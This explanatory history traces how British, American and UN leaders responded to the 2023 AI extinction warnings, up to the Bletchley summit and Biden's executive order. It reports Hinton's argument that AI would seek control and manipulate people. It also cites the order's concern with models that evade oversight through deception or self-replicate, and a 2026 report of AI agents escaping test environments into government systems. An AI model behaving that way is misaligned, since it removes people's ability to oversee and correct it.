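# How governments took up scientists' 2023 AI extinction warnings

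## The 2023 warnings and the policies already in place

In the spring of 2023, leading researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) and the heads of several large AI companies publicly warned that the technology might cause human extinction. Within months, heads of government and the Secretary-General of the United Nations were citing these warnings. By early November, the US president had signed an executive order on AI and Britain had hosted an international summit on its safety. Whether the warnings led to these actions depends on what the scientists asked for and what governments were already doing by then.

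In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter (the pause letter) asking for a six-month halt to training the most powerful AI systems. In May Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most eminent AI scientists, announced that he had left Google to speak about the dangers of AI. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement (the extinction statement) calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

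An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a comparably permanent catastrophe, though some officials in 2023 used the phrase for any very grave danger. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Present harms are those AI already causes, such as biased decisions, wrongful arrests, fraud and disinformation. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It differs from artificial general intelligence, which is AI that would match or exceed people at a wide variety of tasks. UK government analysts distinguished the two because they held that a model's risks come from its capabilities and use, whatever it is called.

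### The pause letter

OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released its model GPT-4 in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, and the institute counted 27,565 by 5 May. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton; Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; and Elon Musk. A few researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also signed, but the heads of the leading laboratories did not.

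The early signature count deserves some caution because the letter leaked before its embargo ended and pranksters added names to it. The organisers said in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that they had since improved their checks and that not every signatory fully agreed with them.

The signatories wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" if the companies did not quickly agree to a public and verifiable pause. They also asked for new regulators devoted to AI, tracking of highly capable systems and the large stores of computing power needed to train them, watermarks on synthetic material, outside audits, legal liability for harm, and public money for safety research.

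The letter warns of propaganda, lost jobs, nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and loss of control of civilisation, but it does not use the word "extinction" or put a probability on any of these risks. It also does not explain how a government would detect a laboratory that went on training in secret, though the institute published separate policy recommendations. In response, a committee of European lawmakers proposed that President Biden and the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, convene a global summit.

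### Hinton leaves Google

Hinton gave his warning alone, in a series of interviews. He was 75 and had helped to develop neural networks, the programs loosely modelled on the brain that ChatGPT and its rivals are built on. On 1 May he wrote on Twitter that he had left Google so that he could discuss AI's dangers "without considering how this impacts Google", according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023). He had once thought that machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but he no longer thought so.

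Two days later, at a conference that Sara Brown covered for the MIT Sloan School of Management, Hinton described how people could lose control of AI. Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that he expected somebody to eventually give AI systems the ability to set their own subgoals. He argued that such a system would soon work out that more control helps with almost any other goal, and would start to seek it. If it were also much cleverer than people, it could get its way by manipulating them, without direct access to any machinery. Neither the pause letter nor the extinction statement included an argument about how a catastrophe might happen.

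Hinton offered much less on remedies. He told the New York Times that scientists should not scale the technology up further until they knew whether they could control it, but by Friday he was calling a pause "utterly unrealistic" in an interview for Reuters' *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'* (2023). He said everybody knows that the way to deal with climate change is to stop burning carbon, but with AI "it's not at all clear what you should do." He wanted politicians involved and a lot of resources put into the problem. The closest he came to a specific request was a global agreement, modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, to restrain the military use of AI. Hamilton (2023), in *The 'godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter*, pointed out that the convention had not prevented chlorine and sarin attacks in Syria.

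Hinton gave no odds either. When CBS News asked him in March how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, he replied, "It's not inconceivable. That's all I'll say," according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*.

Press reports were already mixing up different warnings. DW attributed to Hinton the view that advances in AI posed "profound risks to society and humanity", a phrase from the pause letter, which he had not signed.

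### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* said that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other society-wide dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed by the day of publication, according to the New York Times reporter Kevin Roose. They included Hinton and Bengio, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The three executives' signatures set the statement apart from the pause letter, because the people warning of extinction now included those running the frontier AI companies. The executives' motives soon drew suspicion. Meta's leaders did not sign, including Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. Other signatories included professors at Chinese universities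 and Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia.

The sentence contains no policy, no account of how AI would kill everyone and no estimate of how likely that is. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, left policy out on purpose. He told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, that he had not wanted to press for "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" because a long list "dilutes the message." The aim was to unite experts who disagreed about the specific risks and what to do about them. Some signatories did have specific policies in mind. A week earlier, Altman and two colleagues had proposed an international body resembling the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Altman favoured government licences for the makers of the largest models.

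The same omissions made the statement very easy for a government to endorse. A minister who backed the pause letter would have had to stop companies from training models or explain why not, whereas endorsing the extinction statement only meant agreeing that a problem mattered a great deal. After endorsing it, a minister could pass a law, fund research, hold a conference or do nothing without contradicting it. The center would not necessarily have minded inaction. Its declared purpose was to make severe risks easier to talk about and to let experts see how many others shared their concern, and a prime minister quoting the statement served that purpose even if no policy followed.

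The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further than the one-sentence statement it announced. The signatories had made a claim about how much effort the problem deserves, but the headline made one about the size of the risk: "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". Somebody who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a thousand can sign the statement, since even that chance of losing everybody would justify a great deal of work. Somebody who puts it at one in three can sign too, but the two would be unlikely to agree on how AI compares with nuclear war. It is also unclear whether the headline compares the probability of the event or the number of dead.

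Further down the release, Hendrycks again called for effort, asking for as much as the world had given to nuclear risk. He also named misinformation and malicious use as immediate problems, and the release called for action on the harm AI was already doing, so the center was asking governments to address both extinction and present harms. But more people read headlines than the fifth paragraph of a release. Roose wrote in his opening sentence that day that industry leaders were warning of a risk "on a par with pandemics and nuclear wars", and officials went on to repeat both the comparison of effort and the comparison of size, often without noticing the difference. The comparison of size was still in use in July 2026, when the British foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, likened the catastrophic risks of AI to those of nuclear weapons, according to a machine-written summary, OECD's *UK Foreign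 Secretary Warns of Catastrophic AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026).

### What governments were already doing

The UK government published its main AI policy on 29 March 2023, the day Fortune reported the pause letter. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a white paper (a formal statement of policy plans), proposed to regulate the uses of AI "rather than the technology itself." Existing regulators would apply five principles on safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and the means to contest a decision. The principles would not be set in law at first, and Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, warned that "rushing to legislate too early" would burden business. The white paper illustrated the risks with familiar examples, such as a lender's software that offers worse terms because of race or gender, a chatbot that recommends a dangerous activity, deepfake pornography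 and phishing.

British policy did touch on extinction, however. In a box on risk assessment, the UK government said that a new central team would monitor unlikely but very damaging risks, among them "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence". In the *National AI Strategy* of September 2021, ministers had already said that they took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned" general AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from those of the people it is meant to serve, and promised work on preventing catastrophic risks. These are a few lines in long documents about growth and innovation, and they committed the government to watching and assessing. Still, they show that British officials knew of the idea well before Hinton or the Center for AI Safety put it on the front pages. In the Spring Budget of March 2023, the government had also promised an expert taskforce on foundation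 models, the broadly trained systems that underlie chatbots, as Inside Privacy's *UK Government Adopts a Pro-Innovation Approach to AI Regulation* notes.

American AI policy had grown out of civil rights. The White House science office released its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights on 4 October 2022, after a year of consultation. Its five protections were safe and effective systems, freedom from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice that an automated system is in use, and access to a human alternative. Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer (2022), in *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, gave only examples of present harms: fathers wrongfully arrested by police because of facial recognition, a student falsely accused of cheating by surveillance software, and Black patients who missed a kidney transplant after an AI system underestimated their risk. The Blueprint was not binding, though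 Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer suggested that lawmakers could turn it into law.

The European Union had gone furthest towards binding rules. The European Commission proposed its AI Act on 21 April 2021 (*Europe fit for the Digital Age*, 2021). The draft sorted AI systems by the risk posed by their uses (EU briefing, *Artificial intelligence act*). It would forbid some uses, including general social scoring by governments and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police. "High-risk" uses would require testing, transparency and registration in a public database. The privacy group EPIC thought the bans very limited (*European Commission Proposes Risk-Based AI Regulation, Banning ‘Unacceptable’ Uses*, 2021).

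Regulating AI by its uses works well for a biased loan decision, because there is a lender, a customer and a regulator, but poorly for loss of control, where the danger would come from what a model can do before anyone has chosen a use for it. The scientists' warnings therefore concerned a real gap in this approach. The British government had partly acknowledged the gap when it wrote that many AI risks do not fall within any single regulator's remit.

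### Timeline, March to November 2023

Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, discussed "existential threats" with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on Wednesday 24 May, a date inferred from a student news article of that week, Punching Up's *The AI white paper explained* (2023). The extinction statement came out six days later, so it cannot have been the source of the phrase, although the pause letter or Hinton's interviews might have been. The European Parliament voted to add rules on foundation models to the AI Act after the statement, on 14 June, according to K&L Gates' *European Parliament Adopts Negotiating Mandate on European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). But Reuters had reported a committee deal on generative AI, which produces text and images, in early May. City AM's *No10* places Sunak's autumn speech on AI risk on the Thursday before the summit.

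| Date (2023) | Event |
|---|---|
| March | Britain's Spring Budget promises a taskforce on foundation models |
| 22 March | The Future of Life Institute dates its pause letter |
| 29 March | Fortune reports the pause letter; Britain publishes its white paper |
| Late April | A European Parliament committee agrees proposals on generative AI |
| 1 May | Hinton announces that he has left Google |
| Early May | President Biden meets heads of AI companies at the White House |
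| 24 May | Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| **30 May** | **The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement** |
| 12 June | António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, cites the scientists' warnings |
| 14 June | The European Parliament votes for its version of the AI Act, 499 to 28 |
| 26 October | Sunak gives his speech on AI risk |
| 30 October | Biden signs an executive order on AI |
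| 1–2 November | Britain hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park |

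## Britain: Sunak's use of the warnings and the Bletchley Park summit

On 24 April 2023, five weeks before the extinction statement, Rishi Sunak's government committed £100 million to the Foundation Model Taskforce, the expert group it had promised in March. The main aim was growth. The government's press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, discusses "sovereign" national capabilities and higher productivity, and sets out plans to spend the money on AI infrastructure and on procurement for public services. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, said the taskforce would prioritise safety and reliability because businesses and the public would not adopt the technology unless they trusted it. Nothing in the release concerns extinction or loss of control.

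Parts of the government had already heard much darker accounts in private. *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026) describes several of them, drawing on dozens of mostly anonymous interviews. Executives from OpenAI and Anthropic had told the White House that they did not fully understand what their models were doing, and Henry de Zoete, who joined Downing Street in 2022, arranged for the British government to hear the same briefing. Hinton warned a Cabinet Office minister about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. In early 2023 Altman played Sunak a convincing deepfake of his own voice.

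### The Downing Street meeting

On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. According to their joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats." Most of the statement is about guardrails, international cooperation and the benefits of AI. It doesn't define "existential threats" or explain how one might arise, but the prime minister and three company heads had put the phrase into an official document.

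TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) cites two people with knowledge of the meeting, who recalled that Sunak surprised his visitors by turning to the risks and asking why they had signed a worrying declaration that likened AI to pandemics and nuclear war. That can only be the extinction statement, since none of the three had signed the pause letter, but the statement was not yet public when they met on 24 May. The center must have collected the signatures before publication, so Sunak may have heard about the text early, perhaps from the signatories. Or the two informants, speaking more than a year later, may have mixed up the meeting with a later conversation. No published account settles the matter. A memory error seems the safer assumption, so the anecdote is poor evidence that the extinction statement prompted Sunak's questions.

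### From the extinction statement to the summit announcement

Sunak responded quickly to the extinction statement, sharing it on Twitter with the comment "The government is looking very carefully at this," according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. On the day it came out, he also told broadcasters that people would be worried by reports of "an existential risk like pandemics or nuclear wars", and that he wanted to reassure them. His wording turned the signatories' claim about priority into one about the size of the danger. He promised nothing new, but pointed to his meeting with the company heads and said he would raise the subject with President Biden.

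On 7 June, with Sunak in Washington, his government announced that Britain would host the first major global summit on AI safety. Its press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, cites the extinction statement near the top as a warning from "dozens of leading experts" that AI might "endanger" humanity much as pandemics or nuclear weapons do. Hundreds had signed the statement, and it used the much stronger word "extinction". The release also promotes an AI sector worth £3.7 billion, Britain's freedom to act quickly outside the European Union and a new European headquarters for the American software company Palantir.

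Sunak told Sky News that he would not go in for "scaremongering", but that AI's "creators themselves" had talked about risks on a scale with nuclear war and pandemics, as LBC's *Experts say AI could pose same risks as nuclear war and pandemics* (2023) reported. Many of the signatories were academics with no product to sell, but Sunak relied on the people building the technology, and he continued to do so.

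By 12 June the warning had become vaguer. In his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023), Sunak said "the very pioneers of AI" were warning about dangers ranging from threats to "our values and freedoms" to "the most extreme risks of all." Listeners who had missed the news would not have known that this meant human extinction. He also announced that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes, and he now presented the taskforce's £100 million as spending on AI safety. Hayward (2023), in *Is the government's approach to AI hardening?*, noted the change from April, when the government had put less weight on safety and more on building models for economic growth, but also noted that it had proposed no new regulation.

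The taskforce did change in substance, though. On 18 June the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as its chair and made safety research a key focus in the run-up to the summit, according to the government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, points out that Hogarth had signed the pause letter, which called for a halt to training the largest models. The taskforce he now chaired could only do its work if the companies training those models cooperated.

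TIME reported that the government first asked the companies for their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and that the companies refused. Giving the weights to one government would have invited the same demand from others, and the companies had spent millions on protecting them from theft. Officials dropped the request and privately conceded that they should never have made it. Under the compromise, British testers would question the models on the companies' computers. The companies would not log the tests, because they might use the logs to hide unsafe behaviour, and the testers would not enter classified information. For example, they would ask about a harmless virus to find out whether a model could help make a dangerous one.

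### The Royal Society speech

Sunak made his fullest use of the extinction statement on 26 October, six days before the summit, in a speech at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) began with the dangers of people misusing AI: chemical and biological weapons, terrorism, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He then turned to "the most unlikely but extreme cases", in which humanity might lose control of AI completely, and quoted the extinction statement word for word.

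Sunak quoted the sentence accurately, but he applied it specifically to losing control of a "super intelligence", while Hendrycks had left open how AI might cause extinction.

He then said that the risk was small, that people did not need to lose sleep over it now, and that some experts thought it would never happen. But he argued that the consequences would be "incredibly serious" and that many of the biggest developers of the technology were themselves warning of such risks, so leaders had "a responsibility to take them seriously, and to act."

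Sunak's argument depends mainly on the developers' testimony, because he offered no other reason to think that loss of control was possible. Yet a minute later he said that governments should not rely on the same companies "marking their own homework" for safety tests. These positions are less inconsistent than they seem, because a company that admits its product may be dangerous is usually more believable than one that says its product is safe. The exception is when the admission is also good for business, as critics of the companies suspected it was.

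Sunak concluded that Britain should test models and hold off on laws. "The UK's answer is not to rush to regulate," he said, arguing that government should encourage innovation and that nobody could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand". Instead he announced an AI Safety Institute, which would examine new models for all risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme.

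Dragoș Tudorache, who was steering the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, complained in ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) that it made no sense to see a substantial risk and "do nothing about it." That was unfair to a government spending £100 million to find out more, and testing is a reasonable response to ignorance. But Sunak's appeal to ignorance does not explain why the testing had to be voluntary. Britain's Parliament could have required companies to submit their most capable models for examination without understanding how those models worked. The principle about innovation was probably the more important reason.

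### The Bletchley Declaration

On 1 November the countries at Bletchley Park agreed a joint statement on AI risk, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It does not use the words "extinction" or "existential", or compare AI risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Its closest wording is the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most significant capabilities of frontier models. It describes loss of control as "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The signatories were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they also named disinformation.

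The word "catastrophic" covers extinction, but also a very bad cyber-attack. A government that dismissed the warnings of extinction could therefore sign without embarrassment, which presumably helped get 28 countries and the European Union to agree.

Two ideas in the Declaration came from the scientists. Its first paragraphs cover AI in housing, jobs, health and justice, much as the white paper had, but the signatories then treat frontier models as a source of danger regardless of how people use them. They also accept that developers might fail to control these models.

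The commitments are much weaker than the description of the risks. The signatories agreed to study the risks together, to support an international research network and to develop policies that might "differ based on national circumstances". They encouraged companies to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities. No government took on a duty to test, license or stop anything, so the pause letter's main demand went unmet.

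In UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a written statement of 9 November, ministers reported that summit participants had found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability "particularly pressing". They also admitted that participants had disagreed about which risks should come first.

### The summit's other results

China signed the Declaration alongside the United States. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, emphasized this because some people had told him not to invite China and others had said he would never get an agreement with it. He described the narrower deal on testing as one between companies and "like-minded governments", which seems to leave China out.

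Under that deal, governments and companies would work together to test new models before release. Perrigo (2023), in *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, reported that Sunak did not say how this differed from the access he had announced in June, or whether governments would get the models' weights. Officials had not tried to agree on enforceable limits. Seven companies, among them Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, had published their safety policies at Britain's request.

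Sunak also won agreement for an international report on the state of AI science, which he compared to the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Bengio chaired it, which gave one of the best-known scientists behind the warnings an official task but also obliged him to work with people who disagreed with him. According to Rachovitsa's *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, about 100 experts contributed to the 2025 edition, with advice from a panel representing thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. The experts classed loss of control as a kind of malfunction, alongside bias and unreliability, and treated malicious use and wider effects such as lost jobs separately.

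South Korea and France agreed to host further summits. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese start-up Zhipu AI promised to adopt frameworks for keeping the risks of their frontier models tolerable. These promises were voluntary as well, and Ritchie and colleagues note that the Chinese government did not sign the Seoul declaration.

In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, written for the Institute for Government, a London think tank, Gill judged that the summit's outcomes were at the upper end of what had seemed plausible two weeks earlier, though their focus was rather narrow.

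### Did the warnings cause it?

The extinction statement came too late to explain the taskforce's £100 million or the talk of existential threats on 24 May, and perhaps too late to explain the summit. Ritchie and colleagues write that the three company heads argued at their May meetings with Sunak that Britain could lead an international summit on AI. TIME's sources recalled that Sunak was already planning a summit and invited the company heads to it. Those sources' chronology is shaky, as the story about the declaration shows, but both accounts place the idea in May. A House of Lords committee had already proposed a global AI summit in London in 2018.

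Eight days after the extinction statement, the government announced the summit and cited the statement as a reason. Within three weeks of the statement, the taskforce had a new chair and a new emphasis on safety. The summit press release is good evidence that officials found the statement useful, but weaker evidence that it influenced their decision, since governments often justify a plan with whatever is in the news. Hinton's interviews, the Downing Street meeting and the extinction statement all fell between the announcements of the taskforce in April and its new chair in June, and the public evidence does not separate their effects on the taskforce.

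Tudorache credited the pause letter, saying that Sunak only began to warn about AI in earnest after it. But the taskforce press release, which came out a month after the letter, emphasized growth, so the letter alone had done little by then to change the government's public priorities.

Sunak also wanted Britain to have a role in the world after leaving the EU, and he wanted AI companies to invest there. Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, told ITPro Today that the prime minister had chosen to focus on existential risk partly to avoid duplicating work elsewhere, such as in the G7 group of rich democracies.

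The evidence suggests that public and private warnings turned Sunak's attention to extreme risks over the spring, and that the extinction statement gave him a public reason to announce a summit already under discussion and perhaps influenced when he did so. The taskforce would have existed without the warnings, though perhaps as a body for promoting British AI. The warnings had hardly any effect on regulation that year. BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported that the AI minister, Jonathan Berry, said at the time of the summit that the government planned no AI legislation for the next session of Parliament.

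### British policy since Bletchley

Sunak's government shifted slightly in February 2024, when it wrote that all countries would "in time" want binding rules for the most capable general-purpose systems. It proposed none, and that July Sunak lost the election to the Labour Party, which had promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Labour repeated the pledge in its first programme for government but had not acted on it by mid-2025. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that ministers may have feared losing foreign investment.

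TIME judged that the AI Safety Institute had become the most advanced government testing programme in the world. By January 2025 it had examined 16 models, at least three of them before release. It could find dangers but not certify that a model was safe. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, said the science was "not strong enough" to rule out all risks. The institute often kept its results private and did not disclose whether companies had acted on them, so outsiders had little way of judging whether the tests made any model safer.

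In February 2025 Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the statement from the Paris summit, the third in the series Sunak had begun, though China signed it. In the same month the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Hogarth insisted that the focus had always been on security, but Fortune (2025) pointed out that Sunak had asked the institute to study social harms and that it had invited grant applications on them.

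Rachovitsa sees both decisions as a sharp turn away from AI safety and towards American priorities. She defines security as protecting AI systems from outside threats and malicious people, and safety as also covering accidents and harm to society. The refusal to sign the Paris statement is weak evidence for her view, because the statement concerned "inclusive and sustainable" AI and a government could reject it while caring a great deal about catastrophe. The renaming is better evidence, but ministers expressly dropped only work on present harms. They did not disown the extreme risks described in the scientists' warnings that Sunak had quoted.

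By late 2026 legislation was under discussion again. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee recorded that AI agents had broken out of test environments and got into government systems. On 8 October, Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. On 12 October ministers announced protective measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). In *The UK's AI Security Institute* (2026), Taylor credited the institute with keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese developers, but thought growing calls for regulation had put it in a delicate position.

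The government also proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in October. Smith (2026) writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. This would add the compulsion that Sunak had left out. On 18 November the MPs listed ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, which still included the lack of any legal power to demand access to models and the lack of a power to stop a dangerous system.

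## The White House and the United Nations

Sunak used the scientists' warnings as his main argument for a policy. Leaders in Washington and at the United Nations acknowledged the same warnings but also discussed the harm that digital technology was already doing, usually at greater length.

### Answers from the briefing room

On 30 March 2023, the day after news of the pause letter broke, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether the administration would regulate AI. She replied, according to the White House transcript, that the letter raised challenges "addressed directly" in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. This overstated what the Blueprint covers, since it is a civil rights document that does little to address fears of losing control of civilisation.

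Doocy then quoted an expert who had written that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. The reporters and Jean-Pierre laughed. She complimented Doocy on his delivery, repeated that a "comprehensive process" was in place and thanked him for the drama. The next reporter asked about an American journalist detained in Russia and apologised for turning to "a little more serious topic".

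The expert was Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thought the pause letter understated the danger. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* gives his fuller claim that everyone would die if somebody built a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present circumstances. The exchange shows that a press secretary could laugh off the question without political damage, but not that officials had considered Yudkowsky's argument and found it silly. Doocy had left out the condition that the AI be superhumanly smart, and some of the laughter was clearly for his performance.

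Two months later, on 30 May, the day the extinction statement came out, a reporter asked Jean-Pierre whether Biden agreed that AI posed an extinction risk "right up there with nuclear war and a pandemic." The White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), records no laughter this time. She did not say whether Biden agreed, but said that AI was one of the most powerful technologies of the time and that the country had to mitigate its risks to seize its opportunities.

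Jean-Pierre was repeating a stock line. Biden had posted a version of it on Twitter on 4 May, which Smithsonian Magazine's *White House Urges A.I. Leaders to Consider the Technology's Risks* (2023) reproduced, and a White House *Fact Sheet* (2023) from the same day has almost exactly her wording. Another *Fact Sheet* (2023), from 23 May, repeated the line with "manage" in place of "mitigate". Jean-Pierre also described the extinction statement as a letter "from Elon Musk and CEOs". Musk had signed the pause letter but not the extinction statement, and she did not mention the scientists who had signed it.

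John Kirby of the National Security Council was more direct the next day. According to a White House (2023) transcript, a reporter asked whether the council took the warning of human extinction seriously. Kirby spoke of AI's promise and peril and concluded, "So, yes, we're taking this extremely seriously." It isn't clear whether "this" meant extinction or AI in general.

Officials' tone changed more than the content of their responses between March and May, since both times they pointed to work they had already begun. The obvious difference was that the signers of the May extinction statement included Altman and Amodei, who had met with Vice President Kamala Harris at the White House on 4 May. Biden dropped in on that meeting, and according to the White House (2023) summary, he and Harris wanted companies to address "both the current and potential risks".

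Biden himself came closer to the scientists' worry on 1 June, when he said in his *Commencement Address at the United States Air Force Academy* that he had met eight leading AI scientists in the Oval Office and that some were "very worried that AI can actually overtake human thinking and planning" (Biden, 2023). He gave the subject only a few sentences, in a passage on technologies that might change warfare, and also called AI "an incredible opportunity". He did not name the scientists or say when he had met them, so nothing ties the remark to the extinction statement of two days earlier. He used the word "existential" in the speech, but about climate change.

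### The executive order of October 2023

Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October. The statement of purpose in *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) lists fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, harm to workers, weaker competition and risks to national security. Extreme risks appear later, mainly in a definition and a reporting rule.

The definition covers "dual-use foundation models". These are broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters (weights) that perform very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The order gives three examples of such tasks:

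- making it substantially easier for non-experts to produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- finding and exploiting software flaws automatically in powerful cyber-attacks;
- permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation."

The last example is a form of loss of control, and the order gives it the same legal standing as help with a nerve agent. A model is covered by the order even if its developer has added safeguards against misuse.

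Companies developing these models had to tell the government about their training plans, their protection against theft and the results of their red-team tests, which look for dangerous behaviour. Until official guidance on testing appeared, the reports had to include any tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons or software attacks, and of its potential for "self-replication or propagation".

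Nobody knows for certain what a model can do before it exists, so officials relied on computing power, which they could measure in advance. Until the Commerce Department settled on better criteria, the rule applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Owners also had to report any computing cluster that could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster of that size running at full speed would reach the 10²⁶ threshold in a little under twelve days.

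The pause letter had called for this kind of tracking of capable systems and large stores of computing power. It had also called for a halt, which Biden's order did not impose. A company could train a model of any size as long as it reported it. Still, the reporting was compulsory under the Defense Production Act, whereas Sunak had left testing in Britain to voluntary agreements.

Much of the rest of the order concerns present harms. One of its eight guiding principles is about safety and security, and four are about workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy. Biden promised not to tolerate AI that disadvantages people "already too often denied equal opportunity and justice", and said he was building on the Blueprint. He also wanted labels on synthetic content. Another part of the order deals with biological weapons, for instance by encouraging companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen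 customers' orders, but the danger there comes from people misusing AI.

### Where Biden's concern came from

Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who led work on the AI order, told reporters what had worried President Biden. Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signing new AI order*, reported that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard software that could turn three seconds of a person's voice into a fake conversation. He worried about scammers calling older people in a relative's voice. He also thought the government had acted too late on social media.

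One weekend at Camp David, Biden watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine and kills its crew. Reed, who watched it with him, said that if Biden had not been concerned already, "he saw plenty more to worry about". The film is the only item on Reed's list that involves AI escaping human control.

*The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a profile based partly on interviews with Reed, reports that he invited three experts to the White House that spring from the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit he had helped set up. They told him that society had lost its first battle with AI, over social media, and that the new tools would soon mimic voices and exploit flaws in computer code. Reed said the White House worried about homemade bioweapons, but added that "we're just as worried about what scammers can do."

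Labour and civil rights groups also pressed the White House to deal with real-world harms, and Biden took questions to his science adviser, Arati Prabhakar, according to Fortune's *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks will be coming* (2023).

Boak and O'Brien's article does not mention the extinction statement. This omission proves little, because Reed was promoting the order and an anecdote about the president's dog makes a better news story than a sentence from a non-profit. But Reed had no obvious reason to hide the statement's influence, and the worries about fakes and fraud that he described fit much of what Biden signed.

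Concern about telephone scams and older people's savings does not explain the reporting rule, which sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and includes questions about self-replication. Someone involved in drafting the order was thinking about extreme capabilities. The idea could have come from the company heads, the scientists Biden met, national security officials or the donor-funded advisers described in press reports that autumn. The scientists' public warnings may have made such a rule easier to adopt, but there is no direct evidence that they led to it.

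### Harris's speech in London

On 1 November, during the Bletchley summit, Harris gave a speech at the US embassy in London. *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023) described two dangers: AI-enabled cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale and "AI-formulated bio-weapons that could endanger the lives of millions". She said people often called these the existential threats of AI because they could endanger "the very existence of humanity".

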